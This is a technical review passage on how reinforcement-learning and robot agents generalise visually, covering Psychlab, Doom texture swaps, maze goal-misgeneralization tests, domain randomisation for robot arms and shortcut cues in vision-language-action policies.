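### What a failure to learn shows

UNREAL learned each Psychlab task from scratch through reward, so the results show what its design can learn in each task and are only indirect evidence of what an agent trained on laser tag can see. Laser tag might, for example, have taught it to detect motion in a way that the dot task didn't. A more direct test would be to freeze the network of an agent trained on laser tag and check whether a simple classifier can identify the direction of motion or the positions of several bots from the network's internal activity.

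Failure in these tasks also doesn't prove that the agent couldn't see what it needed to. In a task with two answers, guessing earns a reward on about half of the trials. To do better, the agent has to discover from the reward alone that the right answer depends on how the dots move, whereas a human participant is told this in the instructions.

Leibo and colleagues compare UNREAL with monkeys, which also have to learn such tasks through reward. In one well-known study, the experimenters taught macaques first to look at a fixed point, then to look at a single target, then to do so with moving dots on the screen, and finally to choose a target according to the dots' direction. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a similar curriculum might work for agents. The staircase doesn't provide one, because even its easiest level is the complete task. Google DeepMind included easier versions of the motion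 and tracking tasks in the platform's June 2018 release.

The human results come from one expert observer, who was also an author of the paper. One observer is enough for the main conclusion about acuity, because if one person can see the gap at 84 × 84, the image contains the information needed to see it. But one observer is much weaker support for the claim that UNREAL and humans have similar thresholds for Glass patterns, because thresholds vary from person to person.

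### Later agents and the problem of guessing

Later results on change detection show that an agent's failure can depend on how it was trained. In *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (2019), Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues trained agents on a version of the task. They also trained some of the agents on contrastive prediction, in which the network must use its memory to pick out the images that really come next from a set of alternatives. The full agent could also look up past experiences in a separate store. They then tested every agent with new colours and delays.

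| Agent | Training conditions | New colours, intermediate delays | New colours, longer delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Network without memory | 26.4 | 24.2 | 24.7 |
| LSTM | 26.4 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| LSTM with contrastive prediction | 48.4 | 41.4 | 42.7 |
| Full agent | 49.1 | 42.2 | 43.0 |
| Human | 47.6 | 48.8 | 46.8 |

The LSTM trained on reward alone did no better than a network without memory, which has no good way to compare two images seen at different times. Adding the prediction objective raised the LSTM's score from 26.4 to 48.4, slightly above the human's. The LSTM could evidently store the information, but hadn't learned to from reward alone. The same may have been true of UNREAL, although it already had other auxiliary objectives.

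The table also includes a held-out test of colour, which the best agents only partly passed. The full agent outscored the network without memory by 22.7 points in training, but by only 18.1 and 18.3 points in the two tests with new colours, about a fifth less. The new colours may account for most of that drop, since the agent did about equally well with intermediate and longer delays. But both tests changed the delays as well as the colours, so confirming this would require a test with new colours and familiar delays.

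Change detection also shows that a percentage of human performance can be misleading. An agent that acts at random scores zero because it hardly ever completes a trial, while one that has learned to complete trials but guesses every answer is right about half the time. The network without memory gets 55% on a scale where random actions score 0% and the human scores 100%.

This probably explains a puzzling result in *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The study compared five methods of training a single network to play all the tasks in DMLab-30, four of which come from Psychlab. After ten billion frames, the agents scored between 101% and 183% of human performance on the laser-tag levels and about 101% on visual search. On change detection, every method scored about 76%. Because the methods' scores differed on many other tasks, such close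 scores suggest that all the agents were guessing.

If so, the same network could beat humans at laser tag while performing at chance on change detection. This is stronger evidence than UNREAL's results, which came from separate training on each task. One of the five methods also used contrastive prediction, but it did not improve change detection. Contrastive prediction helped Faulkner and colleagues' agents, which were each trained on one task, but it may not be enough for a network trained on 30.

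Researchers often combine the 30 scores into one average, as *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does after capping each score at 100%. In that average, an agent that only guessed at change detection would be credited with roughly three-quarters of human ability on that task. *CogArena* (2026), which tests current multimodal agents on interactive psychology experiments, avoids part of this problem by scoring completion and performance separately. It also compares agents with the mean and spread of human scores rather than with a single observer.

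The amount of training matters too. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) lists raw scores for several agents on the DMLab-30 versions of two Psychlab tasks.

| Agent | Training steps | Change detection | Visual search |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 1 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| IMPALA | 10 billion | 29.6 | 80.0 |
| R2D2+ | 10 billion | 30.0 | 79.9 |
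| PPO | 100 million | 30.0 | 76.6 |
| Dreamer | 100 million | 44.3 | 40.1 |

After a billion steps, IMPALA looked incapable of visual search, but it reached 80.0 with more training. On change detection, three agents finished at almost exactly 30, which again looks like guessing. Dreamer, which learns to predict future images and rewards and trains its policy on those predictions, scored well above 30. But its visual-search score was about half the best one, so it may have been guessing on that task.

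These results don't settle whether later agents can track several objects, because neither DMLab-30 nor Faulkner and colleagues' study includes multiple-object tracking among its Psychlab tasks. In the study's closest task, the agent must watch moving blocks in one room, walk to another, and find the block whose pattern of movement has changed. None of the agents in the study did well on it, even under training conditions.

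## What agents rely on when colours stay fixed: Doom enemies and maze targets

Psychlab measures what an agent can learn to see, but not which cue it picks up when several would work. The laser-tag results lack a comparison in which agents train on fixed appearances that are then changed. Researchers have run that comparison in the shooting game *Doom*, using a platform called ViZDoom. Others have trained agents to find an object in a maze, then made them choose between two objects that each matched the original target in one respect.

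### One room, four looks

Serafim, Nogueira and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Deep Q-Network Agent Sensibility to Texture Changes on FPS Games*, used a very simple shooting task. The agent starts in the middle of one side of a square room, and a monster stands still somewhere along the opposite side. The agent can step left, step right and shoot. It gains 100 points for a kill and loses 5 for each shot and 1 for each time step, so an agent that walks straight to the right spot and fires once averages about 75. An agent that never moves or fires scores about −240.

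The room came in four versions.

- Basic: the platform's standard monster, walls, floor and ceiling.
- Caco: the same room with a different monster.
- Flat: plain surfaces, with a dark blue rectangle for a monster.
- Animated: the standard monster in a room whose walls, floor and ceiling show moving patterns.

Serafim and colleagues trained a separate agent on each version with DQN, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward of each action. They then tested every agent on every version.

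| Trained on | Basic | Caco | Flat | Animated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 76.0 | 30.6 | 73.4 | −152.0 |
| Caco | 15.3 | 80.0 | −103.2 | −233.4 |
| Flat | −239.9 | −240.9 | 77.2 | −224.1 |
| Animated | −67.6 | −117.8 | −104.9 | 70.3 |

Each of the four agents learned the version it was trained on, but of the twelve transfers to another version, only the one from Basic to Flat worked. The agent trained on Flat stood in the middle of the Basic room and did nothing.

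The two transfers between Basic and Caco are the most informative because only the monster changes. Both agents moved from side to side, firing constantly, until they happened to hit it. Serafim and colleagues conclude that the agents recognised the room but not the enemy. The agents' behaviour suggests that firing blindly while moving across the room is enough to score 30.6 and 15.3, so these scores may not reflect partial success at transfer. The study doesn't include a scripted policy that does this, which would have been a useful baseline.

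These agents were given greyscale images of 64 × 48 pixels, partly to stop them from relying on colour. In these images, the red monster and the blue rectangle differed only in brightness and pattern. Without colour, the agents learned to rely on other details of a monster's appearance rather than its outline.

### Changing one surface at a time

When the whole room changes, the new look of either the monster or the background could cause a failure. A follow-up study by Serafim, Nogueira and colleagues (2021), *Assessing the Robustness of Deep Q-Network Agents*, tested the same four agents with every combination of swapped monster, wall, floor and ceiling textures.

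| Agent trained on | Test room | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Blue rectangle, 8 different backgrounds | 75 to 77 |
| Flat | Standard monster, the same 8 backgrounds | −241 to −238 |
| Basic | All 16 mixtures of Basic and Flat | 64 to 80 |
| Basic | Only the walls animated | 57 |
| Basic | Only the floor animated | −152 |
| Animated | Floor animated, 4 mixtures | 53 to 71 |
| Animated | Floor still, 4 mixtures | −54 to −24 |

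The agent trained on Flat gives the clearest result in either study. Its score depended on whether the monster was the dark blue rectangle, and the background made almost no difference. The agent had correctly learned to ignore the scenery and go for the target, but it recognised only that rectangle as a monster.

The agent trained on Basic coped with every mixture of Basic and Flat surfaces, but animating the floor alone lowered its score from 77 to −152, although the monster's pixels hadn't changed. Serafim and colleagues suggest that it couldn't tell the animation from the monster. The agent trained on Animated did well only when the floor was moving. It may have learned to find the monster as a still patch against a moving floor, a cue that a still floor would have removed.

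They also blended the rooms gradually. As the standard monster turned into the Caco one, the Basic agent's score fell fairly steadily, from 77 through 68, 52 and 49 to 29. In the blend from Basic to Animated, the same agent still scored 73 at the halfway point but dropped to −133 at 75%. Testing only up to the halfway point would have suggested that the agent copes with moving backgrounds.

Both studies use the same four trained networks, only one for each version of the room, and another agent trained on Flat might have accepted the standard monster. The studies show that an agent trained on one look can master a task and still depend on that look. Because none of the four agents trained with random looks, the studies can't show whether randomisation prevents this.

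### Does varying the textures in training help?

An earlier Doom experiment made that comparison with held-out textures. *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future* (2016) introduced an agent that learns to predict how quantities such as its health and number of kills will change after each action. To test generalisation, the researchers made 100 randomly textured versions of the mazes in which the agent fights, using 90 for training and 10 for testing, with no texture appearing in both sets. An agent trained in a simple maze with one fixed look generalised poorly. One trained in more complex mazes with several textures did better, and agents trained on the 90 randomly textured versions generalised very well.

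This supports the new-values claim for surroundings, since the test textures were new. It doesn't extend to enemies, because the random textures were on the mazes. *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the same practice for a competition agent that trained on ten maps and faced three unfamiliar ones. Its developers randomised the maps' textures in training because this improved generalisation. The unfamiliar maps also had new layouts, so the benefit isn't specific to appearance.

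Agents can also get this robustness without random textures. *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019) compared Doom agents that learned to see from scratch with agents that received features from networks already trained on other visual tasks. The agents that learned from scratch reached the highest scores when training included many textures resembling those in the test, but did badly on new textures when training had little or no variety. The agents with pretrained features coped with new textures even without randomisation. Like DARLA's encoder, the networks that produced these features had learned from data outside the task.

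Randomising can also make a task too hard to learn. *MazeExplorer* (Harries, Lee and colleagues, 2019) presents a Doom-based benchmark in which an agent collects keys in generated mazes, and the walls, floor and ceiling can be given new textures every episode. With random textures on, two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, couldn't learn even a single maze in which the keys and the starting point never moved, so there are no scores to compare with and without random textures.

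The benchmark's published comparison varies the layout and keeps the textures constant. An agent trained in one completely fixed maze collected 5.3 of 9 keys in new mazes of the same size, while an agent acting at random collected 2.3. Training on ten mazes with random starting points and key positions raised the agent's score to 8.3. Harries and colleagues include sample code that trains an agent with fixed textures and then tests it with random ones. But the code also trains on one maze and tests on ten, so a fall in score could come from the new layouts.

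Their failed runs affect how we should interpret scores on any randomised level. An agent may score low under random appearances because it had been relying on appearance or because it never learned the task. A low score can show reliance on appearance only if the agent has already succeeded with fixed appearances.

### Giving the agent a map of object classes

If agents learn textures instead of objects, one remedy is to label the objects for them. Huang (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation*, trained agents to fight eight built-in bots in ViZDoom using ordinary colour images, a class map, or both. A class map labels each pixel with a category such as wall, opponent or medical kit. During training the labels came from the game engine and were perfect. In some of the tests, a separate network predicted them from the image.

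On the training map, the agent with only the class map and the agent with only colour images each averaged 15.2 kills per game, while the agent with both averaged 19.3. Huang then changed the wall textures but not the opponents. The colour-image agent scored 11% fewer kills, and the agent with both inputs scored 1% fewer with perfect labels and 5% fewer with predicted ones. When the floor textures changed too, the colour-image agent's average fell no further, but the agent with both inputs and perfect labels fell to about the level it had reached with predicted labels.

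These figures are for class maps added to the image, and Huang gives none for the class map alone on the repainted maps. If the labels were perfect, repainting could not lower the score of an agent that saw only the class map, because a wall would be labelled as a wall whatever its texture and the agent's input would stay the same.

When an agent uses predicted labels, the labelling network, which was trained on the original textures, has to generalise instead of the policy. Huang measured the network's accuracy by overlap, the area where the predicted and true labels agree divided by the area that either one covers. For opponents, whose appearance stayed the same, the overlap fell from 0.75 to 0.62 when only the walls changed, and to 0.61 when the floor changed as well. This shows that a network can get worse at recognising an unchanged object when its surroundings change. The Basic agent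 had similar trouble with an animated floor.

An 11% loss is small compared with the collapses in performance in Serafim and colleagues' rooms. Huang's new textures were a much smaller change, and the opponents looked the same as in training. Huang treats the result as a side experiment that needs more textures to support a firm conclusion.

### The yellow line and the yellow gem

All of these tests change how something looks and record how far the agent's score falls. They can show that the agent relied on something that changed, but often can't show what it was. The maze experiments instead give the agent a choice.

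The original version appears in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The target was always both yellow and a line, so the reward didn't distinguish colour from shape. They then tested the agent in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line, where choosing the gem meant following colour rather than shape. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to it.

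Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined the images the agent received and found that, in many trials, it may have gone to the gem because the line was invisible, rather than because it had learned colour. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, a square is then only two or three pixels wide, and thin objects can disappear. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time.

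How much of the 89% could this explain? Suppose an agent has no preference at all. It goes to whichever object it can see, and if it sees both or neither, it reaches each one first half the time. If v is the share of trials in which an object is visible, the agent reaches the gem first in a share

½ + ½(v_gem − v_line) = ½ + ½(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.65

of trials. Disappearing lines could turn complete indifference into an apparent 65% preference for the gem. That is a serious flaw in the test, but it doesn't get to 89%.

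Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the flaw and reran the experiment in small mazes of 5 × 5 squares without dead ends, where both shapes stayed visible. They redrew the objects in pure colours so that the gem and the line were exactly the same yellow. Training an agent now took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than a thousand agents, usually 100 for each set-up, and test each on 1,000 new levels. Agents heading for a yellow line crossed an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object in 80% of trials as a full preference.

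Most of the 100 agents trained on the yellow line again strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference, so vanishing lines did not fully explain the preference for the gem.

### Which colour, exactly?

When the next test replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now chose the line over the gem. An agent that had learned "go to yellow" should still have chosen the gem, because green is no more yellow than red.

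Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that this happens because the network receives the red, green and blue values as three separate grids. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so a yellow line shows up equally well in the red and green grids, and an agent can learn to find it in either. Training gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Which grid the agent uses matters only when it later meets an object that appears in just one of them.

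| Grid the agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both stand out, so shape can decide | Only the gem stands out |
| Green | Only the gem stands out | Both stand out, so shape can decide |

On this account, an agent that relies on the green grid goes to the gem in the first test because the red line doesn't appear in that grid. The same agent may go to the green line in the second test. An observer would infer a colour preference from the first test alone, but a shape preference from the second alone.

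To check the idea, they trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds and made each choose between a red line and a green line. The choice should reveal which grid the agent used. The agents divided about evenly. Those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56).

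This account leaves a good deal unexplained, and one result counts against it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a red line against black, which is visible only in the red grid. If the account were right, these agents should all have preferred a yellow line to a red gem, because they had only one grid to use, both objects are equally bright in it, and only the line has the right shape. About half went for the gem, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

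The 100 agents in each set-up differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Of another 512 agents, all trained on a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated well. With only one agent, as in the original maze experiment and each of the four Doom rooms, researchers can't tell whether a result is typical or rare.

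### What a conflict between cues can show

The maze test is a cue-conflict test, like the one with a blue opponent and a red barrel. It measures something different from a test with random colours.

Two agents could learn to shoot red opponents in different ways. One always goes by outline, while the other goes by colour when it sees red and by outline when it doesn't. If the tester gives the opponents random colours and puts nothing else red in the room, both agents keep scoring. Their scores show that they can manage without the original colour, but not how they behave when it is present. The second agent would shoot a red barrel if the tester added one.

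The conflict test has the opposite limitation. An agent that shoots the barrel may still recognise a blue opponent that appears alone, and only the random colours would show this. It is worth running both tests, especially if the agent will later work in places where the old colour appears on other objects.

How clearly a conflict test separates two cues also depends on the objects it uses. The vanishing lines show that both objects must be equally visible at the agent's resolution. The green line shows that the tester's categories may not match the agent's, since "colour" turned out to cover at least two cues. Following the wrong cue is a mistake only by the designer's standards, because nothing in the original agent's training made the line a better answer than the gem.

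### Many pairs of objects

Testing hundreds of pairs of objects is one way to avoid relying on an unlucky pair. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents on targets that were black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, a diamond, a plus or a ring. Some agents had one target throughout training, and others had a second target in a later stage. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. The objects included a colour and two shapes that no target had used. The agents saw these test mazes at 128 × 128 pixels, with each object in a square 16 pixels wide.

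They summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Every object gets a score V, and the chance that the agent picks object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in about 90% of the rest, leaving out near-ties. The agents' choices among unfamiliar objects were thus fairly consistent, though nothing in training had required this.

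Here shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of what the yellow gem had suggested. But the strength of each feature varied so much that this rule is little help in predicting what a particular agent will prefer. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black was the weakest target feature. The maze walls were also black, so the colour did little to distinguish a target, and agents trained on black targets relied on shape.

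Brown and Young trained each agent with one random seed, so any single agent's result could be due to chance, though averages over many agents are more reliable. Their agents also used a different network, different objects and larger images from those used with the earlier maze agents, and any of these changes might explain why their agents favoured shape.

Brown and Young's two-stage agents often kept a preference for the first target's colour or shape after a second stage of training on a target that had neither. So an agent that learns to follow red before anyone varies the colours might keep some of that preference afterwards. Brown and Young didn't test this with random colours, since each stage of training had a single fixed target.

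## Robot arms trained with randomised appearance

All the agents discussed so far were tested in simulation. Roboticists want policies that also work on real robots, but a physical arm learns slowly and can break things while it explores. They therefore often train a policy in simulation and then run it on the real robot, whose camera images look quite different. Policies trained with random textures and lighting have worked on real robots, which is the strongest argument that randomising appearance can do more than stop an agent from relying on a shortcut.

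### Reality as one more variation

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, reason that if simulated images vary enough, a real image may be just one more variation to the network. The simulated ones don't have to look realistic. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, write the goal as

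supp(p_real) ⊆ supp(p_random),

where the support of a distribution is the set of images it can produce. The designer widens the training range until real images fall inside it.

Random checkerboards don't reproduce wood grain or the noise of a particular camera, so in practice the condition holds only roughly. A policy that works on a real robot therefore works with appearances it wasn't trained on, which supports the new-values claim. It also works with real motors and friction, so its success is some evidence of carry-over too.

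Tobin and colleagues tried the idea on a detector, a network that estimates an object's position. They trained it on labelled positions, without reward, and used ordinary planning software to move the arm. The target's own colour and texture changed at random, as the bots' do in the recoloured laser-tag levels, so the detector had to rely on shape and size. Its error averaged about 1.5 cm on real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation, and a robot using it picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell markedly when training used fewer than 1,000 textures.

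Besides random textures, the detector needed irrelevant objects in its training scenes to handle clutter. Its error on cluttered real tables was 1.8 cm when it trained with these objects and 7.2 cm when it trained without them. The detector trained without them still did well when the target stood alone.

Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, trained whole policies by reward. During training, a second network that estimated future reward received the exact positions of everything in the simulator, while the policy received only colour and depth images. On a real arm, policies trained with randomisation succeeded in all five attempts at each of three tasks: picking up a block, pushing it forward and moving it to a target. Policies trained without randomisation always succeeded in simulation but failed all 15 real attempts.

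Five attempts is a small sample, since a policy that succeeds 55% of the time would pass all five in about one of every 20 sets. But the difference between 15 successes and none is too large to attribute to chance.

Random textures and lighting were not enough here either. When Pinto and colleagues kept both but stopped varying the camera's position, the policies failed every attempt at two of the tasks and succeeded in four out of five attempts at the third.

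James, Davison and Johns (2017), in *Transferring End-to-End Visuomotor Control from Simulation to Real World*, removed one kind of variation at a time. Their arm had to pick up a cube and drop it in a basket. It again learned without reward, by imitating movements that a program computed in the simulator. Each row below gives results from 32 trials on the real arm.

| Left out of training | Distractors in the test | Reached the cube | Grasped it | Completed the task |
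|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing | Yes | 89% | 75% | 75% |
| All randomisation | No | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Distractors | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distractors | Yes | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Complex textures (plain colours instead) | No | 100% | 69% | 44% |
| Changes in camera position | No | 100% | 9% | 3% |
| Shadows | No | 81% | 46% | 19% |

The policy trained without distractors shows why carry-over needs separate evidence for each axis. It completed the task every time on a bare table in a real room it had never seen, but never when other objects were present, often going straight to the basket without trying to reach the cube. Testing only on the bare table would not have revealed this failure.

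### Where the method stands

Recent work uses more realistic materials and harder tasks. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* trains a humanoid robot to open doors using an ordinary colour camera. A teacher policy first learns by reinforcement learning from exact simulator data. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher from images and improves through further reinforcement learning. The robot succeeded on real doors 83% of the time, compared with 80% when experts controlled it remotely and 60% when novices did.

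The success rates of 5–20% without randomisation come from simulated doors with textures not used in training. Training with plain random colours and varied lighting raised success to 66–70%. Using a tenth of the available textures raised it to 78–79%, and using all of them raised it to 81–86%. This is direct evidence for the new-values claim, and most of the benefit came from random colours and varied lighting. Lighting also mattered when all the textures were used, as success at pulling doors open was 56% with fixed lighting instead of 81%.

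*RoboRender* (2026) criticises random textures for producing incoherent images that still don't match real materials and lighting, and proposes generating photorealistic ones instead. Other recent experiments suggest that appearance may not be the most important thing to vary. Jin and colleagues studied vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that use networks pretrained on images and text to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In more than 10,000 real trials, varying the camera position and table height in training helped more than varying backgrounds or lighting.

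A small experiment in *AffordSim* (2026) also supports this. Four policies trained in simulation had to put a real banana on a plate. When training randomised backgrounds, lighting and object positions, they succeeded in 20%, 10%, 40% and 50% of trials. Without random object positions, the figures were 0%, 0%, 10% and 10%. When only the lighting randomisation was left out, one policy's success rate fell by 10 points, or one trial out of ten, and the other three did no worse.

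Jin and colleagues also found that randomising appearance at every frame worked better than randomising it once per episode. In laser tag, randomising at every frame would also stop an agent from learning a bot's colour early in an episode and using it until the end.

### Dai and colleagues' two arms

In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) worked only in simulation so that they could change one thing at a time. Moving a policy to a real robot changes everything at once, so success there doesn't show which changes the policy can handle.

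Their agents earned a reward of 1 for moving the end of a robot arm to within 10 cm of a red ball. The Fetch arm reached for balls on a table. The Jaco arm's task was harder because the balls could be anywhere in a 40 cm cube and the agent had to set the speed of each joint. Every agent saw a 64 × 64 colour image, and half also received readings of the positions, angles and speeds of the arm's joints. Half the agents trained with the simulator's default look. For the other half, the colours and textures of everything except the ball changed randomly at every step. Training used five random seeds for each combination of arm, inputs and appearance, which gave 40 agents.

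This design reverses the laser-tag one, in which the target changes colour and the arena's textures do not depend on that colour. Here the target stays red while everything else changes, so "go to red" remains a useful rule. Randomisation only makes the rule less reliable, because a patch of floor or arm may also be red.

The table gives the percentage of balls reached within 20 steps. In each cell, the first figure is for agents trained with the default look and the second for agents trained with random looks.

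| Test | Fetch, camera only | Fetch, with joint readings | Jaco, camera only | Jaco, with joint readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default look | 100 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 65 | 100 / 99 |
| Yellow ball added | 99 / 97 | 88 / 100 | 28 / 64 | 45 / 99 |
| Blue ball added | 100 / 97 | 100 / 100 | 72 / 65 | 91 / 99 |
| Red cube added | 78 / 91 | 24 / 96 | 27 / 64 | 26 / 97 |
| Dim light | 47 / 89 | 33 / 98 | 87 / 47 | 59 / 44 |
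| Image noise | 98 / 99 | 99 / 97 | 64 / 58 | 48 / 90 |
| Reflective table or floor | 45 / 97 | 57 / 99 | 73 / 43 | 62 / 95 |
| Camera moved 20 cm | 1 / 9 | 0 / 15 | 39 / 14 | 40 / 36 |
| Invisible robot | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 92 |

Only the first row tests a change that training randomised, the colour and texture of surfaces. Training never included extra objects, dim light, noise, reflections, a moved camera or an invisible arm, so the other eight rows test whether the training carries over to other kinds of change.

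Training with random textures made the Fetch agents much better at handling reflections and dim light, neither of which appeared in training. The benefit was less consistent for the Jaco. For Jaco agents given joint readings, randomisation raised the score on reflections from 62% to 95% but lowered the score in dim light from 59% to 44%. Dim light also darkens the ball, the only object whose appearance never varied in training. Moving the camera made every agent perform much worse, as the experiments on real arms would suggest.

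Dai and colleagues conclude that the agents trained on the default look mainly looked for large amounts of red. Adding a yellow ball reduced the Jaco agent's performance far more than adding a blue one, and yellow also produces high red values in the network's input, as it did for Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents.

### Did randomisation remove the preference for red?

The red-cube row suggests that it did, since the randomised agents with joint readings scored 96% and 97%. A second experiment makes this doubtful. Dai and colleagues took the best agent of each type and moved the added object among nine positions. They concluded that the object's position hardly mattered because the scores varied little, but the averages are far below those in the table. With the red cube, the randomised Jaco agent with joint readings fell from 97% to 46%, even though it was the best of five seeds.

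The added object may have hidden the ball or got in the way in some of the nine places, but this can't explain all of the failures. The same agent scored 91% with a yellow ball in nine places, 45 points higher than with the red cube. Both objects were as wide as the target, so they should have blocked the view about equally. The difference suggests that the agent was still drawn to red.

For the Fetch, the best randomised agents scored 50% and 49% with the cube in nine places, compared with 44% and 35% for agents trained on the default look. Randomisation helped, but much less than the main results imply. To stop agents relying on red, a designer would have to recolour the ball as well. If there were several objects, the designer would then need another way to tell the agent which one to reach for.

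Salter, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-Privileged Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to control a simulated Jaco arm in scenes with randomised appearance and distractors. The agents did almost as well in new scenes drawn from the training range. Harder tests added four or eight more distractors, with colours and textures not used in training. The paper's proposed agent learned to mask irrelevant parts of the image with help from a second agent that had access to the simulator's data. It lost about 11% of its score on the arm task in these tests and generalised better than the alternatives. Because the extra distractors also had new colours and textures, we can't tell whether their number or their appearance caused the loss.

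### What changed inside the networks

Dai and colleagues also examined the agents' image-processing filters by generating images that strongly activated each one. Agents trained on the default look had simpler, more colourful filters, and for the Fetch, many second-layer filters responded to red. Agents trained with randomised appearance had more edge detectors in the first layer. Their second layer had filters that responded to something like the ball, a red patch surrounded by blue-green. These filters are more specific than ones that respond to any red, but they still depend partly on colour, which fits the results with the cube.

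To measure how organised the filters were, the researchers broke each one down into spatial frequencies and calculated

H = −Σ p(u, v) log p(u, v),

where p(u, v) is the share of the filter's power at frequency (u, v). A filter of random values spreads its power widely and has a high H. Randomised agents had lower values, so their filters had more spatial structure.

Their networks also responded more similarly to different test conditions. When the Jaco agent had joint readings, randomisation raised the overlap score for its memory-layer activity across those conditions from 0.66 to 1.37. This is consistent with the network discarding irrelevant changes in appearance.

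The randomised agents also depended more on memory. When Dai and colleagues froze the memory at its average value, the Fetch agents trained on the default look lost about one percentage point, while the randomised ones fell from 98% to 66% with the camera alone and from 100% to 84% with joint readings. This is possibly because the colours changed at every step while the ball stayed red, so an agent could identify the ball as the patch that stayed red from one image to the next. If so, the randomisation introduced a cue that is missing from real scenes, where colours don't change at every step. Freezing the memory of agents trained with random looks that stayed constant within each episode would help test this.

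### Joint readings and overfitting to random looks

An agent with only a camera has to find its own arm in the image as well as the ball. Joint readings give the arm's position directly, but agents didn't always use them. The Fetch agent trained on the default look had exact readings but still relied on seeing its gripper, according to saliency maps. When the arm was made invisible, only the randomised Jaco agents with joint readings kept working, at 92%. Random colours may have made the arm so hard to see that the readings became an easier way to locate it. The other agents may have failed because they relied on seeing the arm, or because an image without one was so unfamiliar.

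The most surprising result is the 65% in the first row of the table. The randomised Jaco agents without joint readings were nearly perfect on random looks but missed about a third of the balls with the plain default look. Dai and colleagues had expected the default look to be an easy case within the random range, and they call this failure overfitting to the randomised visuals. Agents trained with random looks that changed only between episodes had the same problem, so the flickering did not cause it.

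This is a problem for the argument that reality is one more variation, because an appearance can fall within the training range without the agent ever practising on it. Suppose a scene has four surfaces, each with one of 64 equally likely plain colours. Any particular combination appears about once in 17 million images. Dai and colleagues' agents trained on at most 20 million, so they would see it about once on average. Whether they handle it depends on how well they generalise from similar images, and adding gradients and patterns makes the exact combination rarer still. The gap disappeared when agents had joint readings, so a wider range of appearances isn't the only remedy.

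### Robot policies that neglect the instruction

A policy that takes written instructions can fail in another way, by inferring the task from the scene and ignoring the instructions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* studies this in vision-language-action models. These models mostly learn by imitation, where training adjusts the policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, with no reward for completing the task. If the background always matches the instruction, a policy can reproduce every action using the background alone.

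In one simulated task, a robot was told to move a cube to a mat on the left or right. In training, the background was always brown for left and white for right, and the researchers swapped the pairings for the test. They ran similar tests with camera viewpoint as the cue. In tests on a real robot, the cue was the colour of a cup, either alone or together with a blue towel in the background. The table shows some of the results.

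| Cue | Policy | Success, familiar pairings | Success, swapped pairings | Followed the cue when swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint (simulated) | π₀ | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| Viewpoint (simulated) | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Background (simulated) | π₀ | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Background (simulated) | SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| Cup colour (real) | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour (real) | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
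| Cup colour and towel (real) | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Cup colour and towel (real) | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The policy π₀ performed well with familiar pairings, but the instruction had almost no effect when the cue contradicted it. SmolVLA never followed the cue in the simulated tests but usually failed anyway, so a policy that rarely uses shortcuts isn't necessarily robust. SmolVLA-V1, which uses a different vision-language model from SmolVLA, followed the cue every time with the cup and towel. The same demonstrations can therefore produce a strong shortcut in one policy and a weak one in another. The real-robot results come from one training run per condition, so part of that difference could be due to chance.

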